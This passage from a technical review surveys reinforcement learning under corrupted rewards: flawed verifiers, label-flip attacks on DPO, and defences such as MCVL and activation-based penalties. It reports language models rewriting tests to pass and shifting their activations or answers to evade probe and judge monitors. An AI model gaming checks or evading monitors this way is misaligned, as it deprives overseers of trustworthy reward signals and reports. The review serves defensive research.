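Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 but the answer key has 15. A model gives the answers 12, 12, 15 and 9. The verifier accepts only 15, so the right answers get an advantage of −0.5 and the wrong answer 15 gets 1.5. This happens whenever the question comes up, so further samples only reinforce the mistake.

On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so q is 1. If 40% of the model's wrong answers match the key, p is 0.4 and J is −0.4. On a correctly labelled question, J is 1. If half of the questions have a wrong key and the two groups are otherwise similar, p averages 0.2 and q averages 0.5, so J is 0.3. A correction based on these averages treats J as positive on every question, although half of them need the opposite sign. With q = 0.5, the forward correction would give the wrong answer 15 a weight of 0.5 and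 each right answer a weight of −0.5.

The wrong labels in the mathematics test were especially easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. The model already tended to give those answers, and training made it more confident in them. When every label was wrong, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean labels.

In the tests where the corrections worked, right answers kept the higher average reward. The injected flips ensured this by design, and in the format test, right answers stayed ahead in every format. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the findings in the same way, saying that the corrections work for class-conditional noise, where the error rate depends only on whether the answer is right, and fail when errors depend on the question. Using separate error rates for each question would fix the problem in principle, but anyone who knew which labels were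 wrong could remove them instead.

The assumption can also fail with a real checker and a correct key. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on different answers to the same question. This may be partly because some questions are harder than others. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* recommends combining its corrections with a better verifier when errors depend on features of the answer that the model can change.

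### Correcting the source of the errors

Better verifiers improve scores about as much as the corrections do. Gupta and Joshi report that sending rejected answers to TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points in its developers' study and made each training step take 6% longer. The appeals-only runs described earlier did worse than the plain checker on three of four models, perhaps because they rechecked only about a tenth of the rejections. Another team had a language model recheck the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, which added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. A third verifier, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards.

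Rechecking the labels was the only remedy the review found to work for wrong answer keys. Fixing faulty program tests may also take less work than correcting for their errors. In one dataset, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested nearly every remedy against only one kind of error, and had not tested either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the results may not apply to other models.

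### Deliberately flipped preferences

The errors in all these experiments are accidental or random. Gupta and Joshi describe how faulty answer keys, software and judges can corrupt a verifier's rewards, and how a model can tamper with the rewards itself, but their scheme doesn't include an outsider who alters rewards during training. Zhu and Kang's dataset is the closest substitute for such an attack, because an attacker could also put a model's own wrong answers in the key. The forward correction probably wouldn't stop this.

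Researchers have studied deliberate attacks more closely for *preference labels*, which show which of two answers a person prefers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on these labels without a separate reward model, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The label therefore serves as a reward, and an attacker can reverse it by swapping the two answers.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that the attacker can flip up to K of N labels and may choose which ones to flip in order to push the model towards a particular behaviour. They analyse a simple model in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them. Flipping a pair's label changes that pair's contribution to the update by exactly βv, whatever the current weights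 are. Here v is the difference between the two answers' features, and β is again the strength of the pull towards a reference model. The size of this change, β‖v‖, is the pair's *impact score*.

The defender can compute these scores before training without knowing which labels are false, because a flip reverses v but doesn't change its length. Two nearly identical answers have a low score, so the attacker gains little by flipping them. Yang and colleagues propose two ways to use the scores:

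- **Trim-K** removes the K pairs with the highest scores.
- **Soft-Trim-K** keeps every pair but gives the one ranked r among the top K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so the highest-scoring pairs count least. With the paper's settings of K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the weights rise from 0.09 at the top of the ranking to almost 1 at the cutoff.

Like uncertainty weighting, both methods reduce the influence of risky samples whether or not their labels are false. After trimming, K flips can change the average update by at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest remaining score. Removing genuine pairs adds a further error that the paper bounds separately. With 30% of the labels flipped, the limit on the change from flips is 0.43δ. This still leaves the attacker considerable influence, since no remaining pair can contribute more than δ to the update.

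Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 preference pairs from the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured how far each resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the flipped pairs when K is set correctly.

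The gain was much smaller when the attacker chose flips to steer the model towards a target policy. Every version in this comparison penalized the model for moving away from the reference model. With that penalty alone, the divergence was 0.1296. Adding Soft-Trim-K lowered it by 5%, to 0.1232, and adding Trim-K lowered it by 9%, to 0.1176.

The defender also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards or downweights useful data. On the three datasets Yang and colleagues tested, the versions with the penalty came closer to clean training than ordinary DPO did when attackers flipped 20% to 30% of the labels, but with fewer flips the defence could do more harm than the attack. The main experiments trained simple models rather than full language models, using 384 fixed text features, and measured divergence from the clean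 policy rather than answer quality. The exact formula for a flip's impact doesn't carry over to neural networks, for which the researchers have only preliminary results from small models.

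## When the agent itself corrupts the reward

Most of the corrections described so far assume a steady error rate. An agent that can cause errors through its own behaviour changes that rate as it learns. Answers that the verifier wrongly accepts earn a reward, so training makes them more common, and a correction that suited the start of training becomes inaccurate.

### How the error rate grows

Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers at random. It accepts a wrong answer if and only if the answer has a certain feature, which right answers never have. At the start, 5% of wrong answers have this feature, so p = 0.05, q = 0.2 and J = 0.75. A developer measures these rates once and trains on the surrogate (observed − 0.05)/0.75.

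| Wrong answers with the feature | J | Average surrogate for a wrong answer | Average surrogate for a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 1.13 | 1 |

The model can gain from the feature long before J reaches zero. From the first step, a wrong answer with the feature always earns an observed reward of 1, while a right answer earns 0.8 on average. This doesn't show in J because J averages over all wrong answers.

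Measuring the rates again would not help. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the surrogate turns an observed 1 into −1 and an observed 0 into 9. Wrong answers then average 0 and right answers average 1, as intended. But a wrong answer without the feature always gets 9, so the model would learn to give wrong answers that the verifier rejects.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, formally modeled this kind of corruption by making the observed feedback depend on both the true feedback and the state the agent has just reached. The agent's actions can therefore alter the feedback it observes. They also built a simulated 3D world where the positions of movable blocks store the reward. As an everyday example, they describe a personal assistant that earns better ratings by changing what its user wants.

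A verifier's error rate can also rise simply because the model gets better at writing plausible answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The share of wrong answers it accepted, p, was therefore 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the strong ones, although these figures compare separate models, not stages of one training run.

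### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly, and put errors of their choosing into the checker. Training ran for 500 steps with 256 answers per step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each.

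| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a harmless word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a word tied to a bad method | 0.6 | 2.0 |

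Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 at the same sampling settings, so the last error left them far worse than no training would have. The word tied to that error tended to appear when the models used an unreliable method, and they learned the method along with the word. The harmless word appeared with ordinary, mostly correct working, so scores rose and then levelled off too early.

This checker never rejected a right answer, so q was 0 and J could not fall below 0, but training still collapsed. Answers with the word always earned a reward of 1, while other answers earned 1 only when they were right, which at first was about one time in five. Training so favoured the word and whatever came with it. Once nearly every answer contains such a word, all answers earn the same reward, and nothing pushes the model back.

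Egashira and colleagues predicted the outcome by calculating a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under the true reward. A negative value means that those answers are worse than the model's others. The researchers then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern.

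| Share of answers with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally harmful, but the rarer one died out before the model could learn to exploit it. Phrases that went with good answers spread even when they were rare, and training then stalled.

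The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would turn out. When the researchers stopped accepting near misses on one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A checker that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate close to 1, but it only delayed training, as Qwen switched to Chinese and the error rate fell.

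Triggers that work only some of the time are less dangerous. When the most harmful word got wrong answers past the checker 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word. One likely reason is that a wrong answer containing it then earned only 0.5 on average, less than an honest answer earns once the model solves most problems.

These were deliberately simple errors on one arithmetic task. The same three outcomes appeared in repeat runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never produced the most harmful word, so the error involving that word had no effect, but accepting near misses made its training collapse.

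### Using a trusted check on some steps

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on every tenth step repaired most of the damage where training had stalled, but only slowed the decline where training had collapsed. Preventing that decline required the exact checker on every second step.

In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the trusted steps. By that point, a developer would lose little by dropping the faulty checker.

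Few defences have faced this problem in practice. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested one against triggerable false positives during training.

### Checking an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, proposed a defence that asks how a new experience would change the agent's behaviour. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) works with algorithms that store past experience and train on random samples of it. The agent first learns a reward model and a Q-function from data that contain no tampering. For each new experience, it then does the following:

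1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold δᵣ, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of its networks and trains each for l updates, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs each copy's policy k times for n steps, from the same starting states, and scores it with the agent's current estimates.
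4. If the copy trained with the new experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.
5. It performs an ordinary training step on the stored data, which also updates the reward model.

The score for a run is

Σ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum covers the n steps, R̂ is the reward model and Q estimates what follows. Both stay fixed while the agent compares the copies.

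Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends moving a box upwards, and finds a faulty switch that gives 5. The reward model predicts 0 for using the switch, so the agent checks the 5. The copy that learns from the 5 stays at the switch and scores about 0. The other copy keeps moving the box and, over 30 steps with γ = 0.95, scores 15.7, not counting the final Q-value, so the agent discards the experience. If using the switch did not interfere with moving the box, the copies would score about the same and the agent would accept the 5.

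An outlier filter would reject the reward in both cases. In a test with a similar box, a version that discarded every surprising reward failed to reach the best policy, because some of those rewards carried useful information.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of the policy's true return, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. It also never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With exact simulation and enough runs, ε is at most

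(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward-model error) + γⁿ × (largest Q-function error)

With γ = 0.95, n = 30, a reward-model error of 0.05 and a Q-function error of 1, this comes to 1.0, so the agent is only certain to reject losses greater than 2. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so several smaller losses could add up.

### Results and costs of MCVL

The researchers tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and on three simulated robots: Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. The loopholes included a hidden button that gave a bonus of 50 and simulated sensor faults that inflated the reward. In ten runs per task, undefended agents exploited the loopholes, while MCVL agents performed about as well in all seven tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers reported these results only as curves, which suggest recovered shares close to 1.

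Much of this success may come from the clean data used at the start. In another test, the researchers froze the reward model after training it on that data, then trained the agent on the model's predictions and accepted every experience. This simpler method, in effect a reward critic that never sees a corrupted reward, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a grid world where a supervisor is sometimes absent, while MCVL did well there. The other exception was a tomato-watering task, where the comparison wasn't fair because MCVL had extra help from a simulator that the loophole did not affect.

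Clean data were easy to obtain in these tests. For the grid worlds, the researchers removed the loophole and let the agent practise. For the robots, they used random movements, which were unlikely to find the loophole. In the box-moving task, 300 practice steps were enough for every run to avoid tampering. With no practice, MCVL did no better than the undefended agent.

The standard grid-world settings were l = 5,000, k = 20, n = 30 and δᵣ = 0.05, with rewards scaled to between −1 and 1. Each check therefore takes 10,000 extra updates, as many as the whole main training run, plus 1,200 simulated steps. For Ant and HalfCheetah, which have larger rewards, δᵣ was 2. Checking only surprising rewards affected training times on the robots.

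| Task | Undefended | MCVL | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 75 min | 135 min | 1.8× |
| Ant | 68 min | 206 min | 3.0× |
| HalfCheetah | 65 min | 272 min | 4.2× |

A loophole that adds less than the threshold δᵣ to the predicted reward never triggers a check, so the reward model would learn the false reward as normal. MCVL also accepts tampering that its reward model already scores highly, such as repeatedly collecting a badly designed bonus.

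The agent also needs a good simulator to compare the two copies. The main tests used the real environment's dynamics, although a learned model worked as well in the box-moving task. The reward model can also give wrong results on unfamiliar observations. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten made detection less reliable, even though it changed only what the agent saw.

### Discounting answers that resemble a shortcut

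MCVL predicts what the agent would do, while Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examine a language model's internal activity as it trains on programming problems. The model earns a reward of 0.5 if its program compiles and another 3 if it passes every test, but it can also alter the tests. Wu and Tang allowed this deliberately to study the behaviour, and note that a developer could more simply remove the model's access to the tests.

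Without a defence, the models first tried to alter the tests and failed, then turned to solving problems honestly, and later returned to tampering with more success. They resumed tampering sooner when honest work earned less reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, never went back to tampering.

To detect tampering, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the task properly. They used 60 pairs to find the average difference in the model's internal activations, which gives a *shortcut direction* d, and kept 20 to test it. An answer with activations h gets the score h · d. The learner subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation (or by 0.1, if that is larger) to get z. For answers with a positive z, it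 then reduces the reward r in one of two ways:

- **Subtraction:** r − αz
- **Multiplication:** r × (1 − α/(1 + e⁻ᶻ))

This happens before GRPO normalises the rewards. Wu and Tang write that the activations come from the last token of the prompt, but these would be identical for every answer to the same question, which would make every z zero. Presumably they used activations from the answer.

Suppose half the answers in a group tamper and earn 3.5, with z = 1. The other half compile but fail the tests, earning 0.5 with z = −1. With α = 2, subtraction lowers the reward for tampering to 1.5, which is still the highest in the group. Multiplication lowers it to −1.62, so training favours the honest attempts. With α = 1, multiplication lowers it only to 0.94, and tampering still earns the most. This may explain why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's tampering rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

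The next table compares the two versions with two alternatives, a penalty from a language-model judge and removal of the shortcut direction from the activations as the model writes. Wu and Tang measured tampering on test problems that still allowed it, and the share of problems solved when tampering was impossible. The clean-trained scores come from models trained without the loophole, which solved 15.2% (Phi-4-mini) and 6.8% (Llama-3.2-3B).

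| Defence | Phi, tampering | Phi, solved | Recovered share | Llama, tampering | Llama, solved | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | – | 78.9% | 1.9% | – |
| Direction removed | 72.3% | 6.1% | 0.35 | 53.4% | 3.0% | 0.22 |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 0.49 | 23.6% | 4.3% | 0.49 |
| Subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 0.21 | 47.8% | 3.0% | 0.22 |
| Multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% | 0.77 | 15.1% | 5.1% | 0.65 |

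Multiplication also cut tampering from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. When there was no loophole, it barely changed the share of problems solved. That is surprising, because some honest answers always score above their group's average, and with α = 2 the formula turns any positive reward for those answers negative.

### When the model adapts to the detector

A penalty based on a detector gives the model a new error to exploit, because a tampering answer that the detector misses keeps its full reward. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training, but they checked this only in models trained without the defence, which were not rewarded for evading it.

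In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a similar programming task ten times per method. They penalised answers flagged by either a language-model judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Most runs still ended in tampering. Under the probe penalty, the model first found tampering answers that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe missed more. Under the judge penalty, it learned to make its answers look more legitimate.

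Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, matched or outperformed the real ones, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors leave the agent no pattern to exploit. With the 90% detector, the average reward for tampering was 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

A probe trained on examples of tampering from three earlier runs suppressed tampering much better than the original probe. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the new probe, the model's activations did not shift to evade it. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training problems, the new probe still suppressed tampering, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe.

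An earlier benchmark from the same group, *Steering RL Training* (2025), reported no tampering under a probe penalty. It used only three runs per method, 200 training steps instead of 400, and a simpler probe, so the results are not directly comparable. It also found that penalising flagged answers worked better than leaving them out of training. Opryshko and colleagues found the reverse for MCVL, because stored penalties stop the copies from learning to tamper, so the agent can't predict where a suspicious experience would lead.

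Penalties can work well when detection is reliable. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to tamper from examples it imitated before reinforcement learning. A fixed penalty for detected tampering let its true reward recover and keep improving. Removing the tampering examples beforehand kept tampering near zero throughout, but both remedies required a way to identify which answers involved tampering.

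## Choosing the settings without seeing the true reward

Every defence described so far has at least one setting the designer must choose, and the best value depends on facts a designer under attack rarely knows.

| Method | Setting | What it assumes | If too low | If too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping | Width of the permitted range | True rewards stay inside the range | Alters true rewards | Lets in large false rewards |
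| Trimmed mean | Corruption fraction ε | The share of rewards the attacker controls | Keeps some false rewards | Drops rare true rewards |
| Outlier rejection | Threshold χ | How far true rewards stray from recent ones | Rejects true rewards, including improvements | Accepts false rewards |
| Surrogate reward | Error rates p and q | How often each error occurs | Leaves some bias | Adds variance, and can reverse the order |
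| Surrogate mixed with observed reward | Mixing weight η | Whether bias does more harm than extra noise | Leaves most of the bias | Makes rewards noisier |
| Distributional reward critic | Number of bins | How finely the corruption divides the rewards | Leaves errors that more data can't remove | Has too few examples per bin |
| Uncertainty weighting | α | The corruption level, with α = 1/ζ | Distrusts well-supported actions | Gives no protection |
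| Working back from the attack | Limit on the margin | How far ahead the attacker puts its policy | Adopts the attacker's policy | Gives up reward when nobody attacks |

A learner can estimate some of these settings during training, for example by having a better verifier re-mark a sample of answers or by comparing critics with different numbers of bins. For others, it has to rely on an assumption, and the data may not show whether the assumption holds.

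### When the data cannot settle the question

Suppose a dataset has 100 records of one action and 900 of another, and every reward is 0 or 1. The first action's rewards average 0.75 and the second's average 0.50. The first action may really be better, or its true average may have been 0.25 before an attacker changed 50 of its zeros to ones. Both explanations fit the data equally well. A learner loses an average of 0.25 per choice if it uses the rewards as recorded and picks the first action when there was an attack, or if it allows for 50 false rewards and picks the second when there wasn't.

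Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a case like this to prove that no method can do well on both clean and corrupted datasets without knowing which kind it has. The proof applies when the data contain few records of some actions. With enough records of every action, a learner can manage without knowing what share of them is false.

An agent that collects its own data can keep trying the first action until 50 false rewards barely affect the average. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) provides the wrapper that removes the need to know ζ for agents that learn online in this way.

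### The selection problem

Designers usually choose a setting by training the agent with several values and keeping the one that scores highest. A defender under attack sees only the corrupted score, so the highest-scoring value may be the wrong one.

Suppose one action always gives a true reward of 6 and another always gives 2. An attacker replaces 30% of the second action's rewards with 20, which raises its average to 7.4. The defender tries three different caps on the rewards.

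| Cap | First action, capped average | Second action, capped average | Agent's choice | Corrupted score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 6 | 7.4 | Second | 7.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.4 | First | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Either, at random | 6.7 | 4 |

The corrupted score ranks the caps in exactly the wrong order. It puts the cap of 30, which never changes a reward, first and the only cap that leads to the right action last. Scoring each agent by its own capped rewards wouldn't help, because the cap of 30 would still score highest, with 7.4 compared with 6 and 2 for the others.

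This happens because an undefended agent already looks for the policy with the highest corrupted score. A defence that leads the agent to a different policy has to lower that score, so choosing settings by it favours those that do little. Against the attackers that Banihashem and colleagues study, the target policy has the highest corrupted score by design, so this method can't select a setting that avoids it. The corrupted score is reliable only if the corruption preserves the ranking of policies, as random flips do when J is positive and episodes have a fixed length.

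Observed and true scores can also diverge without an attacker. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Choosing a version of that model by its reward would have meant picking a late one that was less accurate than earlier versions.

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, designers choose settings by testing each one on examples held back from training. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has no equivalent procedure, even when the rewards are genuine. If an attacker tampers with the rewards, any that are held back could be just as corrupt as the rest. Patterson and colleagues mention tuning the agent in a learned simulator of the real system as one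 alternative, but a simulator learned from tampered data would reproduce the false rewards.

### How tuning on true rewards overstates the gain

Researchers can use the true reward to choose a defence's settings because their simulators supply it. Some tune the settings separately for each task and attack, as in the tests of UWMSG and Robust IQL. The published scores then reflect settings that a real defender would find only by luck.

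Picking the best of several settings also inflates the score by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good, each is run five times, and the standard deviation between runs is 20% of the average score. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 20%/√5, or about 9%. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of the ten averages is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best setting looks about 14% better than it is. With 100 settings, it would look about 22% better. If the undefended agent has only one setting, this chance increase looks like a gain from the defence.

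Patterson and colleagues call this *maximisation bias*. The simplest remedy is to rerun the chosen setting with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, and report only those results. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) also recommends separate seeds for tuning and testing, because the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used to find them. New seeds remove the part of the gain that came from chance, but the defence still benefits because its setting was chosen using true rewards.

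### How many runs a comparison needs

Small gains are hard to detect even without any tuning. With five runs each and the same 20% variation, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 13%, so a 5% gain is too small to distinguish from random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 250 runs per agent, compared with about 16 for a 20% gain. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to make these calculations.

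The recovered share is just as noisy. Suppose the clean-trained, defended and undefended scores are 100, 90 and 80. The recovered share is then one half, but with five runs each, the defended score's 10-point gain over the undefended score has a standard error of about 11 points.

A variation of 20% between runs is realistic for simulated robots. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each of its baseline methods 20 times in eight environments. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 22% either side of the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for this interval as the average ± t × (standard deviation)/√n, where n is the number of runs. For five runs, t is 2.78, so 22% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18% of the average. In the hardest environments, the interval was still about 30% after 20 runs because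 the agent sometimes failed to learn.

Language models can vary less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and the standard deviation over three runs was about half a percentage point or less for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is as large as the forward correction's smallest gain over the rule-based checker.

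Scores often don't follow a bell curve either. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran deep Q-learning on CartPole 250 times with the same settings. About 70% of the runs scored around 20, and the rest scored around 250. In an experiment with only three runs, all three would score around 20 about a third of the time.

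They also estimated how often small studies rank algorithms wrongly. They ran four algorithms 250 times with each setting in six small environments, then drew random subsets of the runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With three runs per setting, between 7% and 54% of the simulated papers had the wrong ranking, depending on the environment. With 30 runs, up to 22% did, and with 100 runs, at most 1% did.

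Even identical agents can perform differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah with the same settings, split into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a researcher could have mistaken one group for an improved method.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and others found in 2021 that comparing the averages of five runs per Atari game produces false improvements more than half the time. A rate near one half is expected, because when two methods are equally good, each has the higher average in about half of all comparisons. Agarwal and others propose dropping the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging. This makes the result steadier, but it could hide the fact that a defence fails in one run out of five.

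### Learning the margin over repeated attacks

A defender who faces the same attacker many times could learn the right setting from experience. Nika and colleagues study this for the assumed margin in Banihashem and colleagues' defence. Their game lasts T rounds, and each round has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a margin, and the defender chooses an assumed margin without seeing the attacker's choice.
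2. The environment sets the true rewards, which can change from round to round.
3. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts its target policy ahead by the chosen margin.
4. The defender sees the altered rewards and computes its policy using the assumed margin.
5. The defender learns its policy's true score. The attacker learns the policy, the assumed margin and the probabilities with which the defender chose it.

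The attacker has an unlimited budget and uses a learning algorithm to improve its choices. The last step makes the defender's task much easier because it gives the defender one true score per round, which many defenders under attack would not have.

The first algorithm, Exp3-DARP, relies on Exp3, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's result is visible. The defender gives each of D possible margins a weight, initially 1. It usually picks a margin with a probability proportional to its weight, and occasionally picks one uniformly at random. After the round, it divides the true score by the probability of the margin it picked, which makes up for how rarely it picks some margins. It then multiplies that margin's weight by

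exp(step size × adjusted score / D)

With 20 margins, each has a 5% chance of being chosen in the first round. A true score of 0.4 gives the chosen margin an adjusted score of 0.4/0.05 = 8. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the recommended step size is about 0.059, so the margin's weight rises by 2.4%. Margins that keep scoring well end up with most of the weight.

Regret here is the total true score lost compared with the best fixed margin, judged afterwards on the attacks that took place. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most of order √(T D ln D), where T is the number of rounds and D is the number of margins. With 20 margins and ignoring a constant factor, the bound is about 770 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.077 per round, and falls to 0.0077 per round after a million. If the true rewards can change arbitrarily, no defence can do better than √T growth, even when the defender sees all the true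 rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a good policy, because even the best fixed margin may produce a policy much worse than the best possible policy. The comparison also holds the attacks fixed, but an adaptive attacker would have attacked differently if the defender had never changed the margin.

The second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, needs more information. It assumes that each round's true rewards are independent draws from one distribution, and that the defender sees all of them and the attacker's strategy after the round. The defender keeps an average cost for every pair of real and assumed margins, then shifts probability towards the assumed margins that would do best if the attacker repeated its latest strategy.

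This algorithm's regret depends on how much the attacker's strategy changes. It is of order log T if the attacker's margin is fixed, T^(1/4) if the attacker uses a common learning method called Hedge, and T^(1/3) for a broader class of learning methods. At T = 10,000 these are about 9, 10 and 22, compared with 100 for √T, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

### Defences that ignore the attack's structure

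Nika and colleagues also prove that weaker defences can have linear regret, which means that the average loss per round never shrinks. An undefended agent adopts the attacker's target policy in every round. A defender that ignores the observed rewards because they may have been altered, and learns only from past true ones, can't keep up when the true rewards change each round. It can have linear regret even without an attack, when the observed rewards would have been enough to identify the best policy.

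Using both the altered rewards and the past results isn't always enough. If the attacker can switch between two rules for altering rewards, different true rewards can produce the same observed ones, and a defender that doesn't know which rule applies can again have linear regret. Nika and colleagues conclude that a defence has to use knowledge of how the attack works. This is a worst-case result, and it measures regret against a demanding benchmark, a defender that knows the attacker's rule in every round.

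The experiments used the seven-action, navigation and grid environments from Banihashem and colleagues. Both sides chose from 20 margins between 0 and 0.95, and the attacker cared far more about getting its policy adopted than about keeping its changes small. Over 10,000 rounds with changing rewards, Exp3-DARP's regret grew ever more slowly, while the regret of an undefended agent and of a defender that always assumed a margin of 0.5 grew at a steady rate.

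In the navigation task, the researchers added a learner that ignored the altered rewards and used true scores to search for the best of the task's 512 policies. It began to improve only very late because it had to compare 512 options instead of 20. The grid has about 69 billion policies, so they didn't try this learner there. They also left it out of the seven-action test because that test would have favoured it. With true scores and only seven actions, a defender can simply learn which action is best.

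OMDUCB-DARP settled within 100 rounds in the navigation task and within about 30 on the grid. The researchers published regret curves without final scores, so the recovered shares are unknown. The fixed margin of 0.5 was also a weak baseline, because the attacker could go up to 0.95 and a fixed margin of 0.95 would have covered every attack. The researchers describe the defended policy in a single round of the seven-action task as near-optimal whenever the assumed margin is at least as large as the real one.

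### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair test, the defender has only the information it would have in practice. Researchers can still use true rewards to choose a setting, provided that they do so on other tasks and attacks and then keep the setting fixed. Patterson and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmarking procedure that researchers could extend to attacks. They run every setting a few times in each environment, put the scores on a common scale, choose the setting with the best average, and test it with many new runs. One deep Q-learning agent looked reliable when they tuned it for each environment, but with a single setting for all six, it did worse than random play in two.

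The undefended agent needs as much tuning as the defended one. In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues recommend testing an equal number of combinations of settings for each method. If a defence has one setting with three values and another with two, the undefended agent should also get six combinations. Their example is a standard deep Q-learning program that looked much worse than a new algorithm on LunarLander until they retuned it for that task. In *CRAX*, tightening the limit on each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which was higher than the reward of a fourth method. Tuning the learning rate is particularly important because some corrections, such as dividing the reward by J, have much the same effect as changing it.

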